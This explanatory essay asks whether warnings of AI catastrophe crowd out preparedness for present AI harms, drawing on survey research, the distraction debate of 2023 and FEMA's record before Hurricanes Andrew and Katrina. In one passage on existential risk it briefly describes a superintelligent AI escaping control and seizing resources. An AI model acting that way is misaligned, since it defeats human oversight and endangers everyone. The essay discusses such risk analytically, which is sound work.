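# How preparedness is divided among AI harms of different sizes, and whether warnings of catastrophe crowd out work on present harms

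## What crowding out means and what the dispute is about

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already harm people through discrimination, fraud, loss of privacy and injury to vulnerable users. Many researchers and some heads of AI companies also warn that more capable systems, or malicious people using them, could cause mass deaths or human extinction. Governments, charities and companies prepare for all of these harms with limited money, staff and attention. Critics argue that warnings of catastrophe draw effort away from harms already happening. Their opponents answer that the two kinds of work support each other, or that the rare disasters are the ones being neglected. Disaster agencies and health services have long faced the same problem when choosing between preparing for a flood that comes every few years and preparing for an attack or pandemic that may never come.

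### Preparedness, expected loss and crowding out

Preparedness means the plans, staff, equipment, tests and rules that people put in place before a harm occurs, to prevent it or to limit the damage. *Preparedness* (2017), from the United Nations disaster agency UNDRR, defines the word a little more narrowly, as the knowledge and capacities to anticipate, respond to and recover from disasters. Its examples include contingency plans, stockpiles, evacuation arrangements and exercises. For AI, the definition has to include prevention as well, because a developer's tests before a release and a law against a dangerous use both take effect before anyone is hurt.

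The usual measure for comparing hazards is expected loss, the probability of an event multiplied by the loss if it happens. A hazard that strikes 100 times a year and costs $10m each time has an expected loss of $1bn a year, as does a hazard with a one-in-100 chance each year of costing $100bn. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) calculates an *Expected Annual Loss* for 18 natural hazards. It multiplies the value exposed to a hazard by the hazard's yearly frequency and by the fraction of that value the hazard is expected to destroy, based on past losses. FEMA includes deaths and injuries by counting one death, or ten injuries, as $11.6m.

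That works for hazards with a long record, but an AI catastrophe has no historic loss ratio, so any probability for it comes from judgement. The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, regards this as a difference of degree. He argues that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested, and that decision makers have to use them anyway because doing nothing is also a choice.

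Crowding out occurs when more effort on one hazard causes effort on another to be lower than it would otherwise have been. This definition includes a claim about cause and a comparison with what would have happened otherwise (the counterfactual). Both are easy to overlook when the only evidence is a budget.

### A worked example

Suppose a government faces the two hazards above, each with an expected loss of $1,000m a year. Spending x (in $m) on the frequent hazard cuts its expected loss to 1,000·e^(−x/50), and spending x on the rare one cuts its expected loss to 1,000·e^(−x/200). Protection against the frequent hazard is cheaper. Halving its expected loss takes about $35m, compared with about $139m for the rare hazard. For both hazards, each extra dollar reduces the loss by less than the one before.

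With a budget of 200, the total loss is lowest where the last dollar saves the same amount on either side. If it saved more on one hazard, moving a dollar there would lower the total. Setting the two marginal savings equal gives

20·e^(−x/50) = 5·e^(−(200−x)/200),

where x is now the spending on the frequent hazard. Taking logarithms gives x/50 − (200−x)/200 = ln 4, so x is about 95, which leaves about 105 for the rare hazard. Three changes to that budget show what crowding out is.

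| Budget | Frequent hazard | Rare hazard | Frequent hazard's share | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best split of 200 | 95 | 105 | 48% | 741 |
| 50 moved to the rare hazard | 45 | 155 | 23% | 865 |
| 100 of new money, all for the rare hazard | 95 | 205 | 32% | 508 |
| 100 of new money, free to go anywhere | 115 | 185 | 38% | 497 |

Moving 50 from the frequent hazard to the rare one is harmful crowding out, because the loss from the rare hazard falls by 131 while the loss from the frequent one rises by 255. If the rare hazard receives new money instead, the frequent hazard's share of the funding drops from 48% to 32%, but the amount it receives stays the same and the total loss falls by almost a third. A falling share therefore does not prove crowding out. Even a planner free to divide the new money in any way would have let the share fall, to 38%.

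A steady budget does not disprove crowding out either. Suppose the legislature earmarked all of the extra 100 for the rare hazard, but would otherwise have granted the same sum without conditions. Without the earmark, the planner would have given 20 of it to the frequent hazard, so the earmark crowded out that 20 even though spending on the frequent hazard never fell. If the legislature would otherwise have granted nothing, the earmark crowded out nothing. The accounts look the same in both cases, so testing for crowding out means asking what people would have spent, staffed or enacted without the increase elsewhere.

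Crowding out can reduce the total loss. If the government had started with 150 on the frequent hazard and 50 on the rare one, moving 50 to the rare one would have cut the loss from 829 to 742. The example also assumes that each dollar protects against only one hazard. Emergency planners often try to avoid this through all-hazards preparedness, which means building capabilities that serve many kinds of emergency. If half of every dollar spent on the rare hazard also protected against the frequent one, moving 50 away from the best split in the table would reduce the loss from 645 to 548. Much of the dispute over AI is about how far preparing for catastrophe also protects against present harms.

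### What can be displaced

Talk of AI catastrophe could draw public concern, media and political attention, money and staff, or law-making away from present harms. Evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the others.

Psychologists have proposed that public concern draws on a "finite pool of worry", meaning that people have limited emotional resources for worrying, so a new fear pushes out an old one. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* also considers the rival hypothesis that worry spills over from one danger to the next. In *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) used the pandemic to test the finite pool idea, surveying the same 1,858 UK residents about climate change in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during lockdown. Three of four measures of how serious people thought climate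 change was showed no significant change, and the fourth fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. When asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

Attention to climate change, however, did fall. Tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% of tweets located in the UK in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020. Growth in the total number of tweets is a poor explanation for this drop, because the total would have had to more than double for the number about climate to hold steady. But COVID-19 may not account for the whole drop either, since the previous year had seen climate strikes and Extinction Rebellion protests. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) also found that attention to climate change fell as attention to COVID-19 rose, while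 worry about climate change did not fall.

Researchers can draw the wrong conclusion if they measure only what people talk about or only how much they worry. In work reported in Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change*, Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh also found fewer climate tweets, with less fear and anger in them, and took this as support for the finite pool of worry. But tweets mainly record what people choose to talk about. The repeated survey asked people directly, so it is better evidence on worry.

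The same caution applies to AI, because a person may stay just as worried about biased hiring software and still rank it below extinction when asked which matters more. Salience is this ranking, and it is zero-sum because only one issue can come first. Hoes and Gilardi found in survey experiments that reading about existential risk did not reduce people's concern about current harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, says this finding is evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

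People sometimes give to a new cause without giving less to others. Deryugina and Marx (2020), in *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?*, used US tax data to study household donations after deadly tornadoes. In areas of the same state more than 20 miles from the tornado's path, donations rose by about $2m for each death, and charities located in those areas did not lose donations. Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues, in *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?*, found a trade-off between the two kinds of giving. In the six weeks after a foreign natural disaster, gifts to the American Red Cross rose by 34.9% and political donations fell by 18.8%. Six weeks is too short to tell whether the political donations were lost or only postponed. Still, the two results together rule out a general rule that giving to a new cause always, or never, reduces giving to existing ones. The supply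 of specialist staff probably grows less readily than donations, because training a specialist takes years.

A legislature has limited time and limited willingness to regulate one industry, so a bill on catastrophe could leave less of both for a bill on discrimination. But a single statute can cover both kinds of harm, and in California in 2024 a catastrophe bill failed while bills on present harms passed.

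### Time and size are different scales

The AI debate often sorts harms into "near-term" and "catastrophic" ones. But "near-term" describes when a harm comes and "catastrophic" describes how large it is, so a harm can be both. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the judgements of 272 experts and reports an average estimate of 21.5% for the chance of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 from AI systems with capabilities that may cause mass harm. Small harms can also persist for decades.

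In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) separate four questions that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" combine: how advanced the AI systems are, how far ahead their effects lie, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Biased software in use today, for instance, could entrench inequality for generations, so a current technology can have a long-term impact. They also show how the labels lead people to argue past each other. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument did not depend on its coming soon. The real disagreement was over whether work on the problem today was important and feasible.

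How a catastrophe would come about also matters. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. On the *decisive* hypothesis, the cause is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically a superintelligent system that escapes control and acquires resources faster than anyone can stop it. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience over time, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

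Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a scenario set in 2040. Years of AI-driven manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, job losses and rights violations have weakened trust and institutions. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Already unstable financial markets collapse, public distrust of official information hampers the response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A more resilient society would have recovered from the same attack.

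One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has survived. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and cites the worldwide disruption from COVID-19. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but the world recovered from it, so it doesn't support the part of the definition that needs defending, which is permanence. Kasirzadeh offers the scenario as an illustration, without a probability, and calls for simulations to test the hypothesis.

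Even a modest version of this claim would change the dispute, because work against fraud or surveillance would also be work against catastrophe. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, reach a similar conclusion from a weaker claim. They argue that AI already in use may be a *risk factor*, making a catastrophe from another source more likely or reducing the ability to respond, even if it does not cause one itself. Their examples include an AI arms race between states, which could discourage safety precautions, hinder international cooperation and raise the chance of war.

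Risks with overlapping causes can still compete for resources. Kasirzadeh thinks decisive risks call for centralised control, with international monitoring of advanced AI development like that used for nuclear non-proliferation, while accumulative risks call for a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share their findings. These institutions would each need their own staff and funding.

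### The distraction argument

The distraction argument is the claim that presenting AI mainly as a danger of catastrophe or extinction draws attention, money or lawmaking away from present harms. People made this argument before 2023, but it took its best-known form in response to that year's public warnings.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In a reply published by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023), Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell objected that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms of AI. They listed the exploitation of workers and "massive data theft", a flood of synthetic media that reproduces oppression and damages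 the information ecosystem, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought that fearmongering and hype overshadowed these.

Their complaint was about responsibility as much as attention. They argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" treats the machine as the agent and excuses its builders. They wanted laws that force companies to document and disclose their training data and model designs, and that hold companies responsible for their products' output. The reply is weak evidence of crowding out, because it shows what one letter left out but includes no example of a project or law that lost support because of the letter.

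More warnings and objections followed. Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter (2023) of the Oxford Internet Institute urged readers to focus on today's problems instead of science fiction. At the end of May 2023, more than 350 researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority (Goudarzi (2023)). In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan asked whether that risk was as pressing as the ongoing pandemic and war in Ukraine. They wrote that executives who believed current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut down their data centres.

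In June, *Nature*'s editors told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. They explained in more detail than DAIR how the distraction was supposed to work. Price quotes them as saying that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulating them. They also argued that doomsday talk feeds a race between nations to develop AI and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate about rules.

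BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) describes a simpler mechanism, in which privacy hazards and algorithmic bias look trivial next to the annihilation of humanity. Surveys can test this claim because it is about salience, but surveys of the public cannot test the claim about executives, which is about access to politicians.

Some versions depend heavily on the belief that the catastrophe will not happen. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls existential-risk talk "speculative ideology" and contrasts it with job losses, bias and concentrated computing power, because self-improving or strategically misaligned AI had not appeared. This argument about probability needs to be separated from the argument about displacement. Spending on a catastrophe with a probability close to zero would be a waste even if it displaced nothing, while some displacement may be justified if the probability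 is substantial.

### The answers, and the opposite complaint

The most systematic reply is *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), in which Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument from press articles and blog posts as two premises. The first is that existential-risk discourse increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussion while they advocate self-regulation, lets companies steer public debate towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws for future AI. The second is that these effects distract from real harms today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether the discourse causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

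Swoboda and colleagues see no evidence that warnings of extinction caused the rise in AI investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2bn, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT set off both the investment and the warnings. Executives are prominent in AI policy debates, but they were also prominent in debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played risks down, so their influence probably comes from wealth and position rather than from the warnings. In response to the claim that companies steer debate towards the future, Swoboda and colleagues point out that firms respond to present harms because these damage their brands. Google, for example, took its Gemini image generator offline in 2024 after biased and historically inaccurate pictures caused an outcry.

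Their main example from law-making is California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk from the largest models, partly because it did not address dangers from smaller, specialised ones. They also cite President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and job displacement.

They dispute the second premise, arguing that attention and resources are not always zero-sum, and cite Grunewald's 2023 finding that interest in present harms held steady or grew as extinction warnings spread. They concede some trade-offs. For example, a programme to clean bias and toxic language out of training data might seem ineffective to someone whose concern is existential risk. They conclude that the distraction claims are "largely unsupported".

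"Unsupported" is about right as a verdict on the crowding-out claim, but the analysis does not refute it. The analysis is strongest on cause, since ChatGPT is a serious rival explanation for nearly everything that happened in 2023. It is weaker on the counterfactual. Interest in present harms may have risen and still been crowded out, if it would have risen faster without the extinction warnings. The worked example showed the same thing with a steady budget. Newsom's veto stopped one catastrophe bill from becoming law, but it is little evidence of what a successful one would displace. Although the reasoning should be judged on its merits, readers should know that one of the authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

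Another answer is that society should attend to both. Price asks why anyone should have to choose between short-term and long-term risks when good regulation has to deal with both and early decisions constrain later ones. He accepts that time and money are finite, but thinks this favours a joined-up approach over separate specialisms. Jan Brauner and Alan Chan made a practical case in *Time* magazine that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction threats (Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*). Both answers depend on the overlap being real, and its size will differ from measure to measure. Rules on who is liable for an AI product's output might help with both kinds of risk, while testing whether an AI can help someone make biological weapons does little for a person whom an algorithm has wrongly refused a loan.

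Price also makes the opposite complaint, that people neglect rare disasters. His slogan, "big bang, low bar", means that the worse a potential failure is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He cites the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather would make its seals fail. For a threat to the whole species, he suggests the standard of commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. He therefore thinks that anyone who wants to set the AI risk aside carries a heavy burden of proof, and that *Nature*'s editors did not come near to meeting it.

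A common objection is that a large enough imagined disaster would then justify any precaution. Price accepts this for tiny probabilities but replies that those claimed for AI are far from tiny. His principle establishes that the risk deserves consideration, but it doesn't determine the risk's share of the budget, which depends on what the money achieves. In the worked example, if spending on the rare hazard had no effect, the best amount to spend on it would be nothing, despite its expected loss of $1,000m a year.

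*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects the complaints that people worried about AI catastrophe and people working on present harms make about each other, while warning that these two camps are partly caricatures. The first camp complains that its critics dismiss catastrophe without sound arguments, and that addressing only algorithmic harms may be futile if catastrophe is coming. The second complains that the first is better organised, recruits more students, places sympathisers in influential posts and has shaped how governments respond. According to the paper, some in the catastrophe camp deny that this imbalance of resources exists.

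## The US disaster agency: nuclear war, terrorism and two hurricanes

Critics of FEMA have twice made a version of the distraction argument, saying that preparation for a rare and enormous danger had left the country unready for a frequent one. After Hurricane Andrew in 1992 they blamed the agency's slow response on its secret planning for nuclear war, and after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 they blamed the government's concentration on terrorism. Investigators published budgets, staff numbers and testimony about both storms, so readers can check what natural-disaster work lost and why.

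### Nuclear war planning before Hurricane Andrew

In *Reputation and Federal Emergency Preparedness Agencies, 1948-2003*, the political scientist Patrick Roberts (2004) describes a 1948 report that proposed a peacetime American civil defence organisation for use in natural disasters, even if war never came. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb the next year, the Korean War followed, and civil defence agencies concentrated on nuclear attack for the next two decades. President Carter created FEMA in 1979 to combine civil defence with disaster relief. FEMA's National Preparedness Directorate planned, mostly in secret, how the executive branch would keep working during a nuclear war ("continuity of government").

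Hurricane Andrew reached south Florida on 24 August 1992. In the first three days, state, local and voluntary agencies could feed between 30,000 and 50,000 people, but an estimated 160,000 to 250,000 were homeless. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, gave these figures in testimony to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs in May 1993, published in *Rebuilding FEMA* (1994). Some victims told the auditors they had survived by looting grocery stores.

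In February 1993 Cox Newspapers reported that FEMA had spent almost $12 on its secret continuity programme for each dollar it spent responding to disasters. The Palm Beach Post (1993), a Cox paper, found that most of the agency's budget went to keeping the government mobile in a nuclear war. *Coping with Catastrophe* (1993), a National Academy of Public Administration study that Congress had ordered after Andrew, came out the same month and gave much lower figures, putting the directorate at about 38% of FEMA's staff and 27% of its budget.

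The figures differ because the Academy divided the directorate's fiscal 1993 budget by that of the whole agency, excluding the Disaster Relief Fund, while Cox compared the secret programme with disaster response alone. Cox's comparison therefore left out the agency's spending on flood insurance, fire safety, and food and shelter for people in need. The periods probably differed too, since Senator John Glenn told the hearing that the press reports described spending during the Cold War.

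Both figures could be true of the same year. Roberts says the directorate's 27% was about $100m, which implies a total of about $370m. If FEMA had spent $100m of that on nuclear planning and $8.5m on responding to disasters, the directorate's share would have been 27% and the ratio almost 12 to one.

Neither figure covers everything the government spent on disasters. Glenn put the cost of response and recovery at nearly $10bn since 1988, or around $2bn a year, some 20 times the directorate's budget. Nuclear planning took a large part of FEMA's preparedness spending, but it was small next to what the government paid out after disasters.

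### Why usable equipment stood idle

The directorate kept people, vehicles and communications equipment ready to go anywhere in the country at once. In January 1993 GAO told a Senate subcommittee that these could have helped to plan the response to Andrew, assess the damage and connect local, state and federal officials. According to the testimony, which the National Academy of Public Administration quotes, FEMA did not use them fully. One reason was that the Federal Response Plan, which set out each agency's role in a disaster, had no procedures for calling on them.

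This hurt damage assessment most. Federal officials waited for state officials to say what Florida needed, and state officials waited for local officials, many of whom were victims of the storm themselves. Roberts recounts that when local officials were asked what they needed, they could only answer, "Send Everything!" Yet one of the directorate's programmes had a computer model, which its staff told the Academy had estimated the damage in south Florida to within 10% of the true figure. FEMA apparently did not use the estimate, because the model was untested and nobody had set up a procedure for passing its results to the people running the response.

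Almost 1,900 FEMA employees needed security clearances for their posts, but an internal review board thought that about 300 would be enough. The directorate worked in restricted areas, and the Academy attributed much of the poor communication within FEMA to this "wall of secrecy".

The law was a further obstacle, because Congress allowed FEMA to use civil defence money for natural disasters only if this did not detract from preparing for an attack. In July 1992, a month before Andrew, FEMA's general counsel advised that the Civil Defense Act gave the federal government no authority to respond to a natural catastrophe. This restriction was an earmark, a condition that money be spent only on a named purpose, and it applied to equipment that FEMA already owned.

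"Idle" is slightly too strong, because the directorate sent communications equipment and staff in response to Hurricane Hugo in 1989 and to Florida after Andrew. William Cumming, a lawyer who worked at FEMA from its creation until 1999, told Roberts that the agency had let disaster staff use national security equipment since 1984. He thought the secretive divisions were an easy scapegoat, and that FEMA's real problem was having too few people and too little money for both jobs. But if so, the two jobs were competing for staff and money, which is part of what the critics had said.

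It is harder to show that nuclear planning took money from hurricane preparedness. The directorate's funding came from the national security budget because the government regarded civil defence as part of nuclear deterrence, and the Academy wondered whether the domestic budget could support programmes of that size. Without the nuclear mission, Congress might not have given FEMA the $100m at all. Some FEMA staff, however, told the Academy that congressional committees worked under a fixed ceiling and saw money for a less favoured programme as a loss to a favoured one. If they were right, at least part of the budget was zero-sum.

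FEMA also had problems that more hurricane money would not have solved. It was a small agency with more than 30 political appointees, and its most recent director could not choose his own team because he arrived after all the others were in place. FEMA had no agency-wide strategy and no strong link to the White House. In Florida, relations between Dade County, its cities and the state were poor before the storm, and some builders had violated the building code. GAO found that most state and local governments lacked the training and money to deal with a catastrophe on their own.

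### The reforms of the 1990s

The best evidence that access was a constraint comes from the following summer, when James Lee Witt, whom President Clinton had just appointed as FEMA's director, sent mobile communications vehicles to floods in the Midwest. FEMA already had the vehicles but had reserved them for national security, so it only needed to let disaster staff use them.

Witt then abolished the directorate and reassigned more than 100 defence and security staff. Congress repealed the Civil Defense Act in 1994, and FEMA moved $146m authorised by the Act and $50m of other "defense related" money to natural-disaster and all-hazards programmes. That is about twice what the directorate had spent, because civil defence money also paid for work elsewhere in the agency. This is another reason to be careful with any single figure for FEMA's nuclear spending.

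FEMA's response became faster and its reputation recovered. In August 1993 it had 12 lorries of supplies on their way to North Carolina before Hurricane Emily arrived. But it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from moving money from one hazard to another, because other things changed too. Witt also brought in experienced deputies and cut the number of political appointees, federal spending on disaster aid rose, and, as Roberts points out, no catastrophic disaster struck during his eight years in charge.

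One drawback of the reforms was that FEMA concentrated on natural disasters, although all-hazards preparedness was supposed to cover terrorism too. FEMA declined an offer to train police, firefighters, medical crews and other first responders for attacks with weapons of mass destruction, so the Departments of Defense and Justice trained them instead. One former official says that Witt refused because FEMA lacked the resources, but Witt's account differs. A long-serving employee told Roberts that Witt had "reduced the importance of some hazards at the expense of others". If so, natural disasters had crowded out terrorism, the reverse of the complaint after Andrew.

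### Terrorism grants after 2001

After the attacks of September 2001, Congress placed FEMA in a new Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which began work in 2003. Fear of another attack also led to a smallpox vaccination campaign that year. Grants to first responders show most clearly how the government divided its money between hazards. GAO's *DHS' Efforts to Enhance First Responders' All-Hazards Capabilities Continue to Evolve* (2005), published seven weeks before Katrina, traced these grants from fiscal 2001.

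| Fiscal year | Terrorism grants ($m) | All-hazards grants ($m) | Terrorism share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 130 | 103 | 56% |
| 2003 | 2,500 | 918 | 73% |
| 2004 | 2,925 | 1,000 | 75% |
| 2005 | 2,385 | 960 | 71% |
| 2006 (proposed) | 2,640 | 720 | 79% |

In 2005 nearly three in four dollars went to three programmes that focused on terrorism. The State Homeland Security Grant received about $1.1bn, the Urban Area Security Initiative $885m and the Law Enforcement Terrorism Prevention Program $400m. *Federal emphasis on terrorist threat frustrates local disaster response officials*, an October 2005 article in Government Executive, contrasts this $2.4bn with the Emergency Management Performance Grant, which local governments had traditionally used to prepare for natural disasters and which received $180m, about one-thirteenth as much.

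The comparison is accurate but makes the imbalance look larger than it was, because it includes the three main terrorism grants but only one of the all-hazards grants. With every all-hazards grant included, the ratio is about 2.5 to one. But $715m of the $960m in all-hazards grants went to fire departments, mainly for protection against fire. For an official planning the evacuation of a coastal city, the $180m is probably more relevant than the $960m.

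### All-hazards preparedness and its limits

Money for terrorism preparedness could still have prepared the country for hurricanes if both called for the same skills and equipment. DHS had listed 36 capabilities that first responders needed, and GAO found that 30 of them applied to all hazards. Search and rescue, evacuation, emergency medical care and restoring power are much the same after a bombing as after a storm. One expert told GAO that the response at the Pentagon on 11 September 2001 combined the ordinary routines for handling a plane crash, a building fire, a collapsed structure, a crime scene and a crowd.

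Five of the six exceptions concerned prevention. Intelligence can stop a terrorist attack, but hurricanes can't be prevented, so money for detecting weapons or investigating plots does little for a flooded town. The sixth was the protection of critical infrastructure, where the auditors still saw some overlap because shatterproof glass protects people from both storms and bombs. All-hazards preparedness therefore works best for dealing with the aftermath of an event and worst for preventing one.

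The count of 30 out of 36 is an imperfect measure of overlap because it gives every capability the same weight, whatever its cost, and doesn't account for which equipment a department buys to build it. A rescue team with chemical suits and no boats still counts towards "search and rescue". DHS had derived the list from 15 imagined emergencies, 12 of them terrorist attacks, without ranking the emergencies by probability. The list is evidence that the two kinds of work overlap a good deal, but not that a dollar from a terrorism grant was worth nearly a dollar to a city facing a hurricane.

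### How the earmarks worked

Local officials said they could not buy what they needed. Of 39 first-responder departments that answered a question about DHS's training, exercises and grants, 31 disagreed that these focused on all hazards. Of 69 departments, 37 wanted more freedom to spend on the emergencies they were most likely to face. GAO did not choose the departments at random, so their answers may not represent departments nationwide.

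Terry Ebbert, New Orleans's director of homeland security, asked to use grant money for inexpensive flat-bottomed boats so that police and firefighters could rescue people from floods. Federal officials refused. Ebbert told this to the House committee that investigated Katrina, and the committee included his account in its 2006 report, *A Failure of Initiative*.

But the same committee found that requiring the grants to have a terrorism purpose did not rule out other uses. Suzanne Mencer, who had run the office that awarded the grants, said cities could buy equipment for natural disasters as long as it would also help after an attack. She thought some local officials read the rules too narrowly. Her former colleague Tim Beres said the grants had paid for more than $1bn of dual-use equipment in fiscal 2004, including $925m for radios and other systems that let different agencies talk to each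 other.

Both sides can be right. The rules allowed dual use, but every purchase had to have a use against terrorism. A radio easily meets that requirement, while a boat for flood rescue or equipment for fighting wildfires may not. An earmark like this does little harm to work that serves both hazards, but it cuts off funding for work that serves only the other hazard, even when that work is cheap. Confusion about the rules made the effect larger. Managers in Shelby County, Alabama, believed they could buy chemical suits but not the radio systems that other places were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on.

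The earmarks also affected how people spent their time. Alabama held or joined about 50 emergency exercises a year, and its officials said that federal funding rules required almost all of them to include a terrorist threat. The exercises still had some use for hurricanes. The House committee remarked that the weapon in such a scenario could be "little more than pretext" for practising an evacuation.

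Local money sometimes paid for work that federal grants would not cover. Eric Holdeman, who ran emergency management in King County, Washington, wanted federal money for television advertisements telling residents to keep survival supplies in their cars. He told Government Executive that officials turned him down because the messages did not raise awareness of terrorism. He used the grant for more general advertisements and made the specific ones with a local television station. The earmark made extra work for him, but the advertisements still aired.

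Whether the earmarks crowded out spending on natural hazards depends on what Congress would otherwise have done. The federal government gave little for preparedness before 2001, and a total of $233m that year. The attacks prompted most of the later increase, so without them Congress would probably not have granted $2.4bn for hurricanes and floods. All-hazards grants also grew ninefold between 2001 and 2005. In this sense, the terrorism money mostly added to existing funds instead of displacing them.

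Some grants may have been cut even though the total grew. History News Network's *Desert, Storm*, an excerpt from an article in *Slate*, says that FEMA's main grants for state and local emergency management fell from $270m to $180m between the attacks and August 2004, and that funds for reducing disaster damage in advance were halved. The first claim is hard to reconcile with GAO's accounts, which put all-hazards grants at only $103m in total in 2001, so the two sources must cover different programmes. Even so, the general grant could have shrunk while the total grew, because most of the total went to firefighters.

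The clearest case of substitution was the administration's grant proposal for fiscal 2006. It would have raised terrorism grants by $255m and cut all-hazards grants by $240m, keeping the total almost level at $3.36bn. Most of the cut would have fallen on fire departments.

### FEMA's decline before Katrina

State emergency managers had raised concerns before Katrina. In April 2005 Dave Liebersbach, president of their national association, told a House subcommittee that "the way we are going", the country would be unable within five years to handle a hurricane season like that of 2004. He said the good response in 2004 had relied on older programmes, which would decay if DHS neglected them. In July he wrote to members of Congress about the department's "total lack of focus on natural-hazards preparedness". In mid-August, two weeks before the storm, he and colleagues told Homeland Security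 Secretary Michael Chertoff in person that the department was weakening emergency management.

The warnings carry some weight because they came before the disaster. They were partly about organisation. The July letter opposed Chertoff's plan to move FEMA's remaining preparedness work to a separate directorate. The managers thought this would leave planners and responders out of touch with each other.

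Roberts, writing a year before Katrina, argues that FEMA's reputation for handling natural disasters gave its leaders the power to keep that mission rather than turn to terrorism. After Congress created DHS, the White House and FEMA's political leaders asked a team to redesign disaster response with counterterrorism as a priority, but then they reversed course. The terrorism grants went to another part of DHS, the Office for Domestic Preparedness, which had come from the Justice Department. But FEMA did not keep all the means to carry out its mission, because in 2003 DHS had already moved several of FEMA's preparedness programmes to that office, over the objections of FEMA's director, Michael Brown.

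Brown also said FEMA had lost $80m from its operating budget in fiscal 2003 and $90m in 2004. DHS denied that these were cuts and said much of the money had moved with the work it paid for. An itemised list in *A Failure of Initiative* shows where the roughly $170m went. About $77m helped set up and run the new department, although $31m of this was left over from earlier years. Some $43m paid for audits and investigations of disaster relief. About $44m went to the Office for Domestic Preparedness and the transport security agency, most of it along with functions FEMA had given up. Reorganisation therefore took more of FEMA's money than counterterrorism did, although terrorism had prompted the reorganisation.

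The shortage of people was probably more serious. When Katrina struck, FEMA had about 500 vacancies in an agency of roughly 2,500 positions, and eight of its ten regional directors were only acting. Long-serving staff were reaching retirement age, and FEMA came second to last in a 2005 ranking of job satisfaction in federal agencies. The agency could once send out a hand-picked national team of about 125 people who trained together. Funding for such teams ran out after 2002, their exercises stopped, and they lost their satellite equipment. In June 2004 FEMA's senior field officers warned Brown that the teams were not ready, and the committee found no sign that anyone acted on it.

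The House committee concluded that these weaknesses made FEMA's failure "all but inevitable" in a disaster of Katrina's size, though it also reported that the agency's response was in some respects larger than any before it. The storm led to major disaster declarations in three states and knocked out many local communications systems. Chertoff told the committee that the problem was often that radios did not work at all, which limited how much the money spent on connecting different agencies' radios could have helped. New Orleans ordered a mandatory evacuation only the day before the storm arrived, and first-responder grants did not cover the flood walls that failed.

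Terrorism preparedness contributed to the failure, but it's hard to say how much. The refusal to fund the boats is the most direct evidence, since they were cheap and suited to the disaster that came. But New Orleans could have bought them with its own money, and nobody has shown how many people they would have saved. The evidence that overall spending on natural hazards fell is weaker. The loss of experienced staff and trained teams did more obvious damage, but it had several causes, including retirement and poor management.

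After Katrina, DHS loosened the earmark but kept it. Its guidance for fiscal 2006 let states use the State Homeland Security Grant for catastrophes of any kind, as long as the work also built capabilities related to terrorism. In 2005 the main terrorism grants had received 13 times as much as the general emergency grant. For fiscal 2019 Congress gave the two largest terrorism grants about $1.2bn, roughly three times the $350m it gave the general emergency grant.

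## The US smallpox vaccination campaign of 2003

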